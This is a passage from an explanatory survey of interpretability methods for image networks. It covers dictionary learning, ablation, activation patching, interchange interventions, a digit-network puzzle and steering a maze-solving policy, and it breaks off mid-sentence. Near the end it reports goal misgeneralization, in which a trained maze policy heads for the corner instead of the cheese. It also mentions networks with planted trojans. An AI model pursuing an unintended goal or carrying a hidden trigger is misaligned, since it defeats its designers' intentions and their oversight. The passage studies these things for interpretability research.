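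Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that most activated each of the 100 strongest entries and picked eight entries that were easy to interpret, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched its description exactly. For example, the entry for rear landing gear also responded to the area around the engines, and all its top patches came from Boeing 737s.

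Blurring the part of the image where an entry was most active, along with the surrounding patches, changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random part of the same size. Setting the entry itself to zero at all 49 positions never changed the prediction, and lowered the correct family's score by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for blurring. This comparison somewhat favors blurring, which removes everything visible in up to nine patches and so affects many entries at once. Still, the result suggests that none of these entries was decisive on its own. Someone who wanted the network to ignore landing gear would probably have to find and change a group of them.

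One possible reason is that the dictionary was trained to rebuild activations, whether or not they matter to the output. A channel may respond strongly to grass in a photograph of an aeroplane and have no effect on the "aeroplane" score. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore decompose each channel's contribution to the output instead. Their method, CODEC, starts with the score y of the top-ranked class and calculates

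C(k) = Σ a(k, i, j) · ∂y/∂a(k, i, j)

over all positions, averaging the gradient over ten steps between a baseline and the real input. This gives one number per channel for each image. A sparse autoencoder then looks for groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together.

On a ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, these modes matched individual classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle of the network. They were also more useful for control, since suppressing a class required removing fewer channels across the 1,000 classes tested. In one example, removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two modes closest to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes.

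Some of this advantage is built in, since CODEC uses the class score to calculate the contributions. Adding up the positions also discards where a feature appeared, and the modes were learned only from positive contributions, so they leave out channels that work by lowering a score. CODEC is good for finding which channels work together to produce a class, but it is less suited to finding a feature that affects many outputs in different ways, such as the location of a goal square.

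### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − average x‖²

A dictionary can explain nearly all of a layer's variance and still miss features. Suppose that the total variance is 10 and that a rare feature adds 1 to the activations along its own direction at 0.1% of positions. The feature contributes about 0.001 to that total. A dictionary that explains 99.78% of the variance leaves 0.022 unexplained, which is enough to omit 22 such features.

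The missing part can matter to the task. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear classifier trained on the final output of a ResNet with one trained on the dictionary strengths computed from that output. With the dictionary, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.3% on ImageNet and from 28.8% to 25.4% on pencil sketches. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the dictionary improved accuracy slightly on both. Olson and colleagues suspect that the ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet, but they didn't test this.

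Another problem is dead entries, which never or almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, they can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary in language models, but Fel and colleagues found almost none on DINOv2. An entry can die because it starts out pointing in a direction that activations rarely take, or because a strong penalty suppresses it before it becomes useful. The usual remedies are to raise λ gradually and to restart dead entries using examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Dead entries waste capacity, but they are easy to count and don't mislead anyone.

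### A different dictionary every time

Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random seed can produce a very different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-entry dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds.

This problem also affects image networks, including convolutional ones. Fel and colleagues trained each type of dictionary four times, paired up the entries from different runs to make them as similar as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical. On ConvNeXt, as on three vision transformers, autoencoders were more accurate than the NMF variants but less stable. For 2,000 entries on DINOv2, the results were:

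| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

An average score of about 0.5 could mean that roughly half the concepts reappear with a new seed, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every entry has a mediocre match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined entries one by one and found a real divide between stable entries, which were mostly responsible for rebuilding activations and preserving predictions, and unstable ones, which had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text.

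The unstable entries were not pure noise, because as a group they fell in the same regions of activation space each time, though each seed divided those regions differently. Curves may be a visual example. Detectors at 0°, 45° and 90° cover the angles about as well as detectors at 20°, 65° and 110°, so two dictionaries could have no detectors in common and still both show that the layer encodes the angle of a curve.

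Fel and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row of the table. Each entry has to be a weighted average of real activations, apart from a small correction, so it can't point somewhere that no image would produce. To keep this manageable, they first summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster averages. However, *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that the extra stability comes from starting every run from the same cluster averages rather than from the constraint. If so, the high score shows only that runs with the same starting point produce similar results.

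The archetypal method also matched the final classifier's weights more closely than ordinary TopK dictionaries did. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the dictionary entry closest to the weights that the classifier uses for that class. With 32,000 entries, the average similarity was 0.56 on ConvNeXt and 0.62 on a ResNet-50, against 0.17 and 0.31 for TopK. But in the last layer, averages of real activations are likely to lie near particular classes anyway, so this result may not carry over to the middle of a network.

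Brzozowski and Chung's own remedy concerns the two directions that belong to each entry. The encoder has a direction w for detecting the feature, and the decoder has a direction d for adding it, much like the filter and the pattern in the previous section. They found that in standard dictionaries the product w · d is close to 1 for many entries and close to 0 for many others, and that the second group tends to be uninterpretable. Their method forces

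w · d = 1

for every entry. Adding one unit of the feature to the activations then raises the encoder's own reading of it, before the ReLU, by exactly one. This nearly eliminated dead entries, improved reconstruction and made different seeds agree more closely. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the distinct entries from several runs into a single, more stable dictionary. The evidence for aligned training comes from two language models, so it would need testing on a convolutional network.

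Another approach is to accept that dictionaries differ and translate between them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes tests of this on two vision transformers, with five dictionaries per setting.

### Entries that split or fall silent

As a dictionary grows, one entry often splits into several narrower ones. A "wheel" entry might become separate entries for car wheels, bicycle wheels and wheels seen from the side. None of these is wrong, but an investigator can't count the features in a layer by counting entries. CODEC similarly showed that larger dictionaries gave more modes for each class in a ResNet-50, but the combined modes matched the class no better, so the extra ones were probably redundant.

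A worse problem is *absorption*, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general one. Suppose that "wheel" and "bicycle" have directions at right angles, and that bicycles always come with wheels. Rebuilding a bicycle from both entries at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2, while using a single merged entry incurs a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore produces a "bicycle with wheels" entry, and the "wheel" entry stops responding to bicycles. Someone who sees the "wheel" entry respond to cars, lorries and prams has no reason to suspect this, and removing that entry will leave bicycle wheels untouched.

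The arithmetic is the same as for the boat, so the same pressure reveals a hidden feature in one case and conceals one in the other. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this: for any two entries in an optimal dictionary, each is sometimes active without the other. Both splitting and absorption can follow from the training objective, even if the network keeps the features separate. Dorrell also found that real dictionaries obey such rules on their training data but increasingly break them on less similar data. Someone studying an X-ray classifier should therefore not rely on a dictionary trained on its responses to holiday photographs.

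### Dictionaries from untrained networks

A dictionary entry with a convincing label might reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training dictionaries on language models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. Another language model described each entry and then tried to recognise the text that activated it. In many settings, it did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

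The entries from trained networks were more interesting, however. They became less tied to particular words in later layers, while those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few word fragments at every depth. Entries that are easier to describe score higher, so a detector for a single word can score well.

The same could easily happen with images, since even an untrained AlexNet keeps enough information for a probe to decode colour perfectly. But Heap and colleagues tested only transformers, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent test on a convolutional network.

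*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the dictionary instead of the network. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary whose entries stayed fixed at random directions explained 43% of the variance, against 85% for a normal one. But a probe using five entries per concept scored 0.77 on the random dictionary and 0.85 on the normal one, so good probe scores are weak evidence that training has found meaningful entries. In two layers of CLIP's vision transformer, some trained entries showed clearer concepts than random ones, but in two other layers many remained ambiguous.

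### Choosing a size and checking an entry

Researchers have no accepted rule for choosing the size of a dictionary. On convolutional networks, Gorton used two to eight entries per channel and Sharma almost eleven, while Olson and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32. Kim, Kim and colleagues tried a range of sizes on vision transformers and kept dictionaries that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

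A reasonable approach is to start with two to four entries per channel and keep doubling the dictionary until it passes a limit like this one and the network keeps its accuracy when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. The second condition matters because the classifier may depend on directions that account for little of the variance. Enlarging the dictionary further has drawbacks and may help little. On ConvNeXt, enlarging a TopK dictionary from 512 entries to 32,000 left its similarity to the class directions at 0.17. A dictionary that is too small is also risky, since Melander and colleagues found that modes in later layers became less stable when there were only as many modes as channels.

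The right dictionary size also depends on the question. A smaller dictionary is more likely to have one entry for wheels in general, while a larger one may have separate entries for bicycle wheels and car wheels.

Before trusting an entry, an investigator should look for a close match in dictionaries trained from several other seeds. If there is none, the entry's exact direction is probably arbitrary, even if it lies in a part of the activation space that the network uses. To detect absorption, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting a linear probe for the entry's concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the entry doesn't. If another entry is active on those inputs and points partly in the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept.

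A dictionary entry's label, like a channel's, should also hold at weak activations. Gorton checked this with images from ten equal bands of activation strength. The same test is worth running on the single channel that most resembles the entry, because if the channel does just as well, the dictionary has added nothing for that feature. Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If that copy yields an equally convincing "wheel" entry, the original entry is not evidence that the network has learned anything about wheels.

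## Testing whether the network uses what was found

After finding a channel, direction or dictionary entry for wheels, a researcher still has to test whether the network uses it. The simplest test is to remove the encoding. A stronger test is to copy in activations from another image, and the strongest is to compare the result of that copying with an exact prediction.

### Removing a channel

To ablate a channel, an investigator replaces its activations with values that don't depend on the current image. The channel's importance is the damage this does:

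Δ = average loss after ablation − average loss before

The same idea works for a direction v of length 1. Replacing the activations a with

a + (c − v · a)v

sets the strength along v to c and changes nothing at right angles to it.

Choosing the replacement is hard. The usual options are zero, the average over a set of images, and the value from another image picked at random (*resampling*). In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage that any replacement can do. Deleting information that later layers need causes the damage the investigator wants to measure, but the replacement can also disrupt those layers by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant that gives the lowest loss (*optimal ablation*). Any extra damage from another replacement must then come from spoofing.

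Suppose that a wheel channel equals 10 in one photograph out of ten and 0 in the rest, so that its average is 1. The damage depends on what the next layer does with the channel:

| Replacement | Next layer passes the value on (mean squared error) | Next layer detects values above 0.5 (images wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 10% |
| Average | 9 | 90% |
| Random other image | 18 | 18% |
| Best constant | 9 | 10% |

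Every row deletes the same information, yet in the last column the average looks nine times as damaging as zero, because it makes the channel respond as if every photograph contained a faint wheel. This may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that zero did less damage than the average in a convolutional network. After a ReLU, a channel's normal value is often zero when it detects nothing.

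However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no general reason to expect zero to be neutral. A channel that tracks brightness might be well above zero in every photograph, so setting it to zero would give the next layer an input it never received in training. Layers without a ReLU can have the same problem, since their resting values may be negative. An investigator can check by plotting the channel's values on real images to see whether zero is common.

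Averages and resampled values stay closer to the normal range, but they remove only what varies across the chosen images, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If all those images show cars, the average wheel activation still indicates a wheel, so the ablation removes very little. A resampled value can also clash with the rest of the image, for example by putting a wheel in the sky.

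The choice of replacement value greatly affects the measured damage. When Li and Janson removed parts of the language model GPT-2-small one at a time, optimal ablation caused, for the median part, only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as averaging and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods on that task was therefore due to spoofing. The proportions could be quite different in a convolutional network, where zero is often a sensible value.

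### Copying activations from another image

*Activation patching* uses a specific second image instead of a random one. An investigator might take a photograph of a car and make a copy with the wheels edited out. They run the network on both, save the wheel channel's activations from the original, and run the edited copy again with those activations in place. The fraction of the effect that the channel restores is

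(patched score − edited score) / (original score − edited score)

If the "car" score is 8 for the original, 3 for the edited copy and 6 after patching, then patching the channel restores (6 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 60% of the effect of the wheels. Patching in the other direction, from the edited copy into the original, tests whether the network needs the channel.

The pair of images determines what the test can show. If the images differ only in their wheels, a difference in the asphalt can't explain the result. With unrelated photographs, the patch may transfer other differences too. The patch also copies each activation to the same position, so activations from a wheel in one photograph could end up on the roof of a car in the other.

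Patching may produce a combination of activations that no real image would, even though each value comes from a real image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose two channels' activations for cars fill a disc of radius 1. Measured from the disc's centre, one car lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first channel's value from the first car into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that enough swaps will always produce points outside the original set, unless the activations fill a box whose sides line up with the channels.

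This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also produce false confirmation. Suppose that channels a and b always rise together in real photographs, and that a later unit computes ReLU(a − b − 0.5). The unit's output is zero for every photograph. Copying a = 1 from a car into an image where b = 0 raises the output to 0.5. If the unit feeds the "car" score, the score rises as the investigator predicted, but through a path that the network never uses on real photographs.

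Grant and colleagues built small examples of this kind and found that three common methods shifted activations in language models away from their natural distribution. They stress that this shift doesn't by itself invalidate a result. As a partial remedy, they learn interventions with a penalty for moving activations outside their natural range.

### Predicting the exact output

Patching shows that some activations affect the output. An *interchange intervention* also tests a hypothesis about what they represent. The investigator writes the hypothesis as a small program and matches each of its variables to part of the network. They then run the network on a base image, replace the activations in one of those parts with the ones a source image produces, make the same swap in the program, and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of image pairs for which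 the outputs agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It gets all four possible inputs right, so we might suppose that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy h₁. The program now has 1 for both variables and answers "true". The network has 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "false", because each unit also carries a little of the other input.

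There are 32 such tests, 16 for each variable, and the network fails six, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Interchange accuracy, like probe accuracy, should be compared with a baseline. Here the program's answer is "false" in 24 of the 32 tests, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

Tests with more possible answers are harder to pass by chance. Geiger and colleagues also used images of four handwritten digits in a grid, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: the top right for 0–3, the bottom left for 4–6 and the bottom right for 7–9. If some activations encode the top-left digit, copying them from an image with an 8 there into one with a 2 should change the second image's answer from its top-right digit to its bottom-right one. Activations that affect the output without encoding the top-left digit would be unlikely to produce exactly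 that answer. They also trained a ResNet to have this structure, using the answers the rule predicts after each swap as the correct ones.

### When two channels do the same job

Suppose that the output is the larger of two channels, a and b, and that both equal 1. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 1. Removing both takes the output to 0. The separate effects add up to 0 + 0 = 0, although the joint effect is 1. Other ways of combining the channels give different results:

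| Output | Both present | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single ablations give the right total only in the middle row. In the last row they count the same effect twice.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a real case like the one in the first row, in a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits. Removing either unit 12 or unit 19 alone left most sixes correctly classified, but removing both made the network misclassify a large share of them.

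Testing every pair soon requires a lot of computation, since a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million sets of three. Removing channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal does the most damage, can also miss a redundant pair, because removing either member alone does no damage. Ablating the whole layer and restoring one channel at a time can help. In the first row of the table, restoring either channel brings the output back to 1.

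### Do selective channels matter?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether channels that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network relies on. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A channel that averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set each channel to zero and measured the effect on the whole network's loss.

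Selective channels were no more important than others in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective channels tended to be less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

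Redundancy could explain results like these, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation and instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity across the whole network. In an 18-layer ResNet, a penalty that cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, while a strong reward for selectivity lowered accuracy to about 25%. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell twentyfold. The most selective combinations of channels also became less selective, so the networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single channels to combinations of them.

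Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a VGG network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they used training images to rank the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much setting each one to zero hurt recognition of that scene. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images.

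| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Assuming the network rarely mistook other scenes for ski resorts, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts at first and about 7% after losing 20 channels. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important channels for a scene cut the network's accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

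These findings can all be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues measured accuracy on one class at a time, while Morcos and colleagues measured it across all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one bed-detecting channel from an AlexNet trained on the same 365 scene classes. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by just 0.06 points.

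Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective channel from a network did less damage overall but more damage to the class it hurt most. We should expect this if an edge detector helps a little with every class and a bed detector helps a lot with a few. Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some classes will do badly by chance. But a 10-point drop means 20 more errors on 200 test images, and the classes hurt most were usually related to what the channel detected. For example, a waterfall channel mattered most for recognizing waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

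The studies also chose channels differently. Bau and colleagues picked the channels whose removal did the most damage, whether or not they were selective. A snow detector, for example, may have fairly low class selectivity because snow appears in many scenes. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) chose filters by selectivity. Removing filters selective for a class cut accuracy from 100% to 61.7% across ten classes, while removing equally many random filters cut it by 3.6 points. Selectivity was still an uneven guide, since the gap between the two was only 4.7 points for deer.

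Leavitt and Morcos's experiment shows that training can produce a network that works without selective channels. It does not show that a network which has learned such channels does not use them, so the results of Bau and colleagues are more relevant for editing an existing network.

Strong activation is also a poor substitute for an ablation test. Melander and colleagues found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing groups of features chosen by their activations hurt performance on other classes more than on the class the features seemed to represent.

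### A digit network with a secret rule

In most of these studies, nobody knows the right explanation. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a puzzle with a known answer. He invented a rule that gave every image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the label 0 or 1. He trained a small convolutional network on those labels and challenged others to recover the rule from the network, which had reached 95.58% accuracy on test images. As a hint, he published one image, a handwritten 1.

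Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They started with the 200 units in the network's last hidden layer. Only the difference between the two final scores affects the label, so they could read each unit's effect directly from the final weights. When they reduced the 200 activations to the two combinations that varied most, the images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the arms.

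They then made feature visualizations for all 200 units. Some showed a "1" and others showed its negative, with dark and light reversed. The hint image turned out to lie at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other. This suggested that the network gives the label 1 to anything that closely resembles either image, and 0 to everything in between. After some trial and error, they measured resemblance as

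S = Σ x(c − 0.5)

where x is a pixel of the new image and c is the matching pixel of the hint. Giving the label 0 to a middle band of S reproduced 96.2% of the network's answers.

Casper's actual rule used the total difference between the pixels, D = Σ|x − c|. Small and large differences got the label 1, and medium ones got 0, as Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The two rules look different but are nearly the same. If every hint pixel is pure black (0) or pure white (1), then |x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5), and so

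D = Σc − 2S

A middle band of S then matches a middle band of D almost exactly, with a slight difference because the hint has some grey pixels.

The solvers still had to show that the network worked this way internally. They claimed that 48 units detected the "1", 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing. Their first test, setting detectors to zero, failed because the units for the negative lowered the score for label 1 even when they detected nothing, so zeroing them pushed almost every image to that label. Replacing each unit's activation with its lowest value over the dataset worked much better. On images resembling the negative, removing the 31 units this way cut agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, which is chance level, while removing the other 48 had almost no effect. On images resembling the "1", the results were reversed.

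The final test, *causal scrubbing*, resampled all 200 units at once, using only swaps that should not matter if the explanation is right. A supposedly useless unit could take its value from any image. A detector that should be inactive took its value from another image where it should also be inactive, and one that should be active took its value from an image with a similar S. The network kept 93–94% of its original labels. This is much stronger evidence than removing a few units, because a mistake about any important group should have changed labels.

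This was possible because the layer was small enough to inspect every unit, the final step was a simple weighted sum, the rule fitted in one sentence, and Casper could confirm the answer. He later regretted the hint, which allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside it. For a companion puzzle with a small transformer, the same pair explained how the model worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. Casper thinks the model had learned to interpolate between examples. He described both puzzles as toys and moved on to ImageNet networks with planted trojans, which a later section covers.

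### Encodings spread over many channels

In the digit network, each important unit had one job. If a feature is instead spread over many channels, an interchange test has to swap a direction or several directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activations are

a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base)v

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general version, which transforms the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and transforms the result back. *Distributed alignment search*, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds suitable coordinates by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation until swaps produce the outputs the hypothesis predicts.

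The method has mostly been applied to language models, but in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a Stanford student project, Bunnapradist applied it to a ResNet-18. The network, pretrained on ImageNet, had learned to sort simple drawings into three invented classes. Each class had its own background colour and pair of shapes, such as a circle and a square, and each kind of shape had its own colour. The network classified every test image correctly.

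Bunnapradist then made 60 pairs of images for each of three features, changing only that feature within each pair. The swaps produced the intended class 95% of the time for background colour, 76% for the colour of a shape and 68% for the shape itself. The network therefore seems to have relied mainly on background colour, which was enough on its own to identify the class, though this could not be seen from its perfect test accuracy.

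I trust the ranking more than the percentages. The search looks for a rotation that gives the desired answers, and a rotation of 512 channels has 130,816 adjustable angles, far more than the number of image pairs. A high score on the pairs used for the search could reflect overfitting. The score is more convincing if it holds on new pairs, and if the same search fails on an untrained network or for a hypothesis known to be false. More flexible searches carry a greater risk of finding a spurious match. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear transformation can match any hypothesised program to a network.

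### What an intervention can establish

Several papers from 2026 argue that even a clean intervention supports a narrower conclusion than researchers often draw. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a component's causal relevance (whether it affects the output) from its causal role (what it does), because the same effect may fit different accounts of that role. If removing a channel lowers the "car" score, the channel might detect wheels or suppress a rival class.

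The rest of the system may also respond to the damage. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, which stop singing when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to it. Later parts of a language model can similarly compensate for a removed component, to a degree that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues advise predicting which intermediate quantities should change and which should stay the same, as well as the final output. For the supposed wheel channel, an investigator could check whether removing it weakens car detectors between that channel and the final layer, and leaves the rival class's score unchanged.

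Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. Even if ablating one set of channels changes the network's behaviour, other sets might have passed the same test. They are also cautious about counterfactual claims, such as what the network would have answered for a photograph if it had not detected a wheel. An investigator can rerun the classifier on the same photograph with one channel changed, but this only shows the effect of changing that channel. To make a claim about wheels, the investigator also needs to know that the change removed the wheel from the network's representation and nothing else.

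In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues demonstrate the problem on convolutional networks trained on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which ink hue correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. More images of the original kind would not have helped. If two explanations fit all the data but disagree on 26% of edits, any method that chooses between them without making edits is wrong on at least 13% of edits in the worst case.

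One method keeps a list of candidate explanations and chooses an edit for which the candidates predict different results. It discards the candidates that predict incorrectly and repeats until no edit, up to a chosen size, can separate those that remain. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The remaining candidates may still describe different mechanisms, but if the true explanation was on the original list, they all correctly predict the network's response to every edit up to that size.

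It is hard to ensure that the list of candidates includes the true explanation. In some networks, every candidate relied on a unit that the computation bypassed, so the true explanation was missing. The procedure could still finish normally and give a false guarantee. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees and missed the rest.

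## Changing activations while the network runs

An intervention that tests what a network uses can sometimes also control what it does. *Steering* means changing a network's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the investigator repeats the edit on every run. Networks that play simple games are good subjects because anyone can see whether a character walked to the square the investigator chose.

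The best-known example comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Its input is an image of a whole maze, and its output is a set of probabilities for five actions: moving a mouse up, down, left or right, or doing nothing. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. The network was rewarded when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the training mazes.

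When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, where the network still navigates well but towards something its designers didn't intend. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple model using only three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after allowing for the number of steps, although an ideal maze-solver would use only the number of steps.

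### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team compared the network's activations for the same maze with and without cheese, then looked through the channels that changed. In a layer about halfway through the network, channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. That layer has 128 channels, each with a 16×16 map, or 32,768 activations in total. The researchers moved the cheese around, inspected every map by eye, and found eleven channels that followed the cheese.

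They tested these channels by resampling, which means replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was elsewhere.

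A second measure was less flattering. Over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed on average by:

| Channels resampled | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, as expected. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 / 1.26) remained when the cheese stayed in the same place, so later layers probably also use other information in these channels. The average includes many squares where the cheese hardly affects the best move, which may hide some of the effect of location.

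### Moving the signal by hand

If positive values in channel 55 mark the cheese, then writing a large positive value somewhere else should draw the mouse there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze, and it was roughly nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese, which is only about 0.6.

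The map is also coarser than the maze. Its 16 columns cover a game grid 25 squares wide, so each cell is about 1.6 squares across. To target column 20, counting from zero, an investigator computes 20 × 16 / 25 = 12.8, rounds down, and edits column 12 of the map. A neighbouring square can easily fall in the same cell.

To measure success, the researchers took the cheese out of the maze and scored the shortest path from the start to each target square:

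P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of taking the correct action at each of the t steps. P is a kind of average probability per step, so long paths don't automatically score worse. On 13×13 mazes, the averages over all open squares were:

| Edit | Value written at the target | Average P |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 | +5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven of the cheese channels | +2.3 each | between the other two |
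| All eleven cheese channels | +1.0 each | 0.695 |

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

The score of 0.647 is a per-step average, not a success rate. For a 20-step path with that score, the chance of walking it without a pause or wrong turn is 0.647²⁰, or about 0.02%. With a score of 0.695, it is about 0.07%. The mouse can still arrive after a detour, so the true success rate is higher, but how much higher can't be calculated from P. The team had already described many of these experiments in a blog post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the comments, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time, and to the bottom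 right about 14% of the time.

The average P depended heavily on how far the target was from the mouse's usual path, which runs from its start at the bottom left to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, P was about 0.9 for targets on that path, fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and levelled off at around 0.2, which is what a mouse choosing among its five actions at random would score. The edit still helped at these distances, because the unedited mouse headed elsewhere and scored even lower, but it gave little control. The high scores near the path aren't strong evidence of control either, since the mouse was already likely to go that way.

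### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit changes the whole layer at once. The *cheese vector* is the difference between two sets of activations for one maze, both recorded with the mouse at the start:

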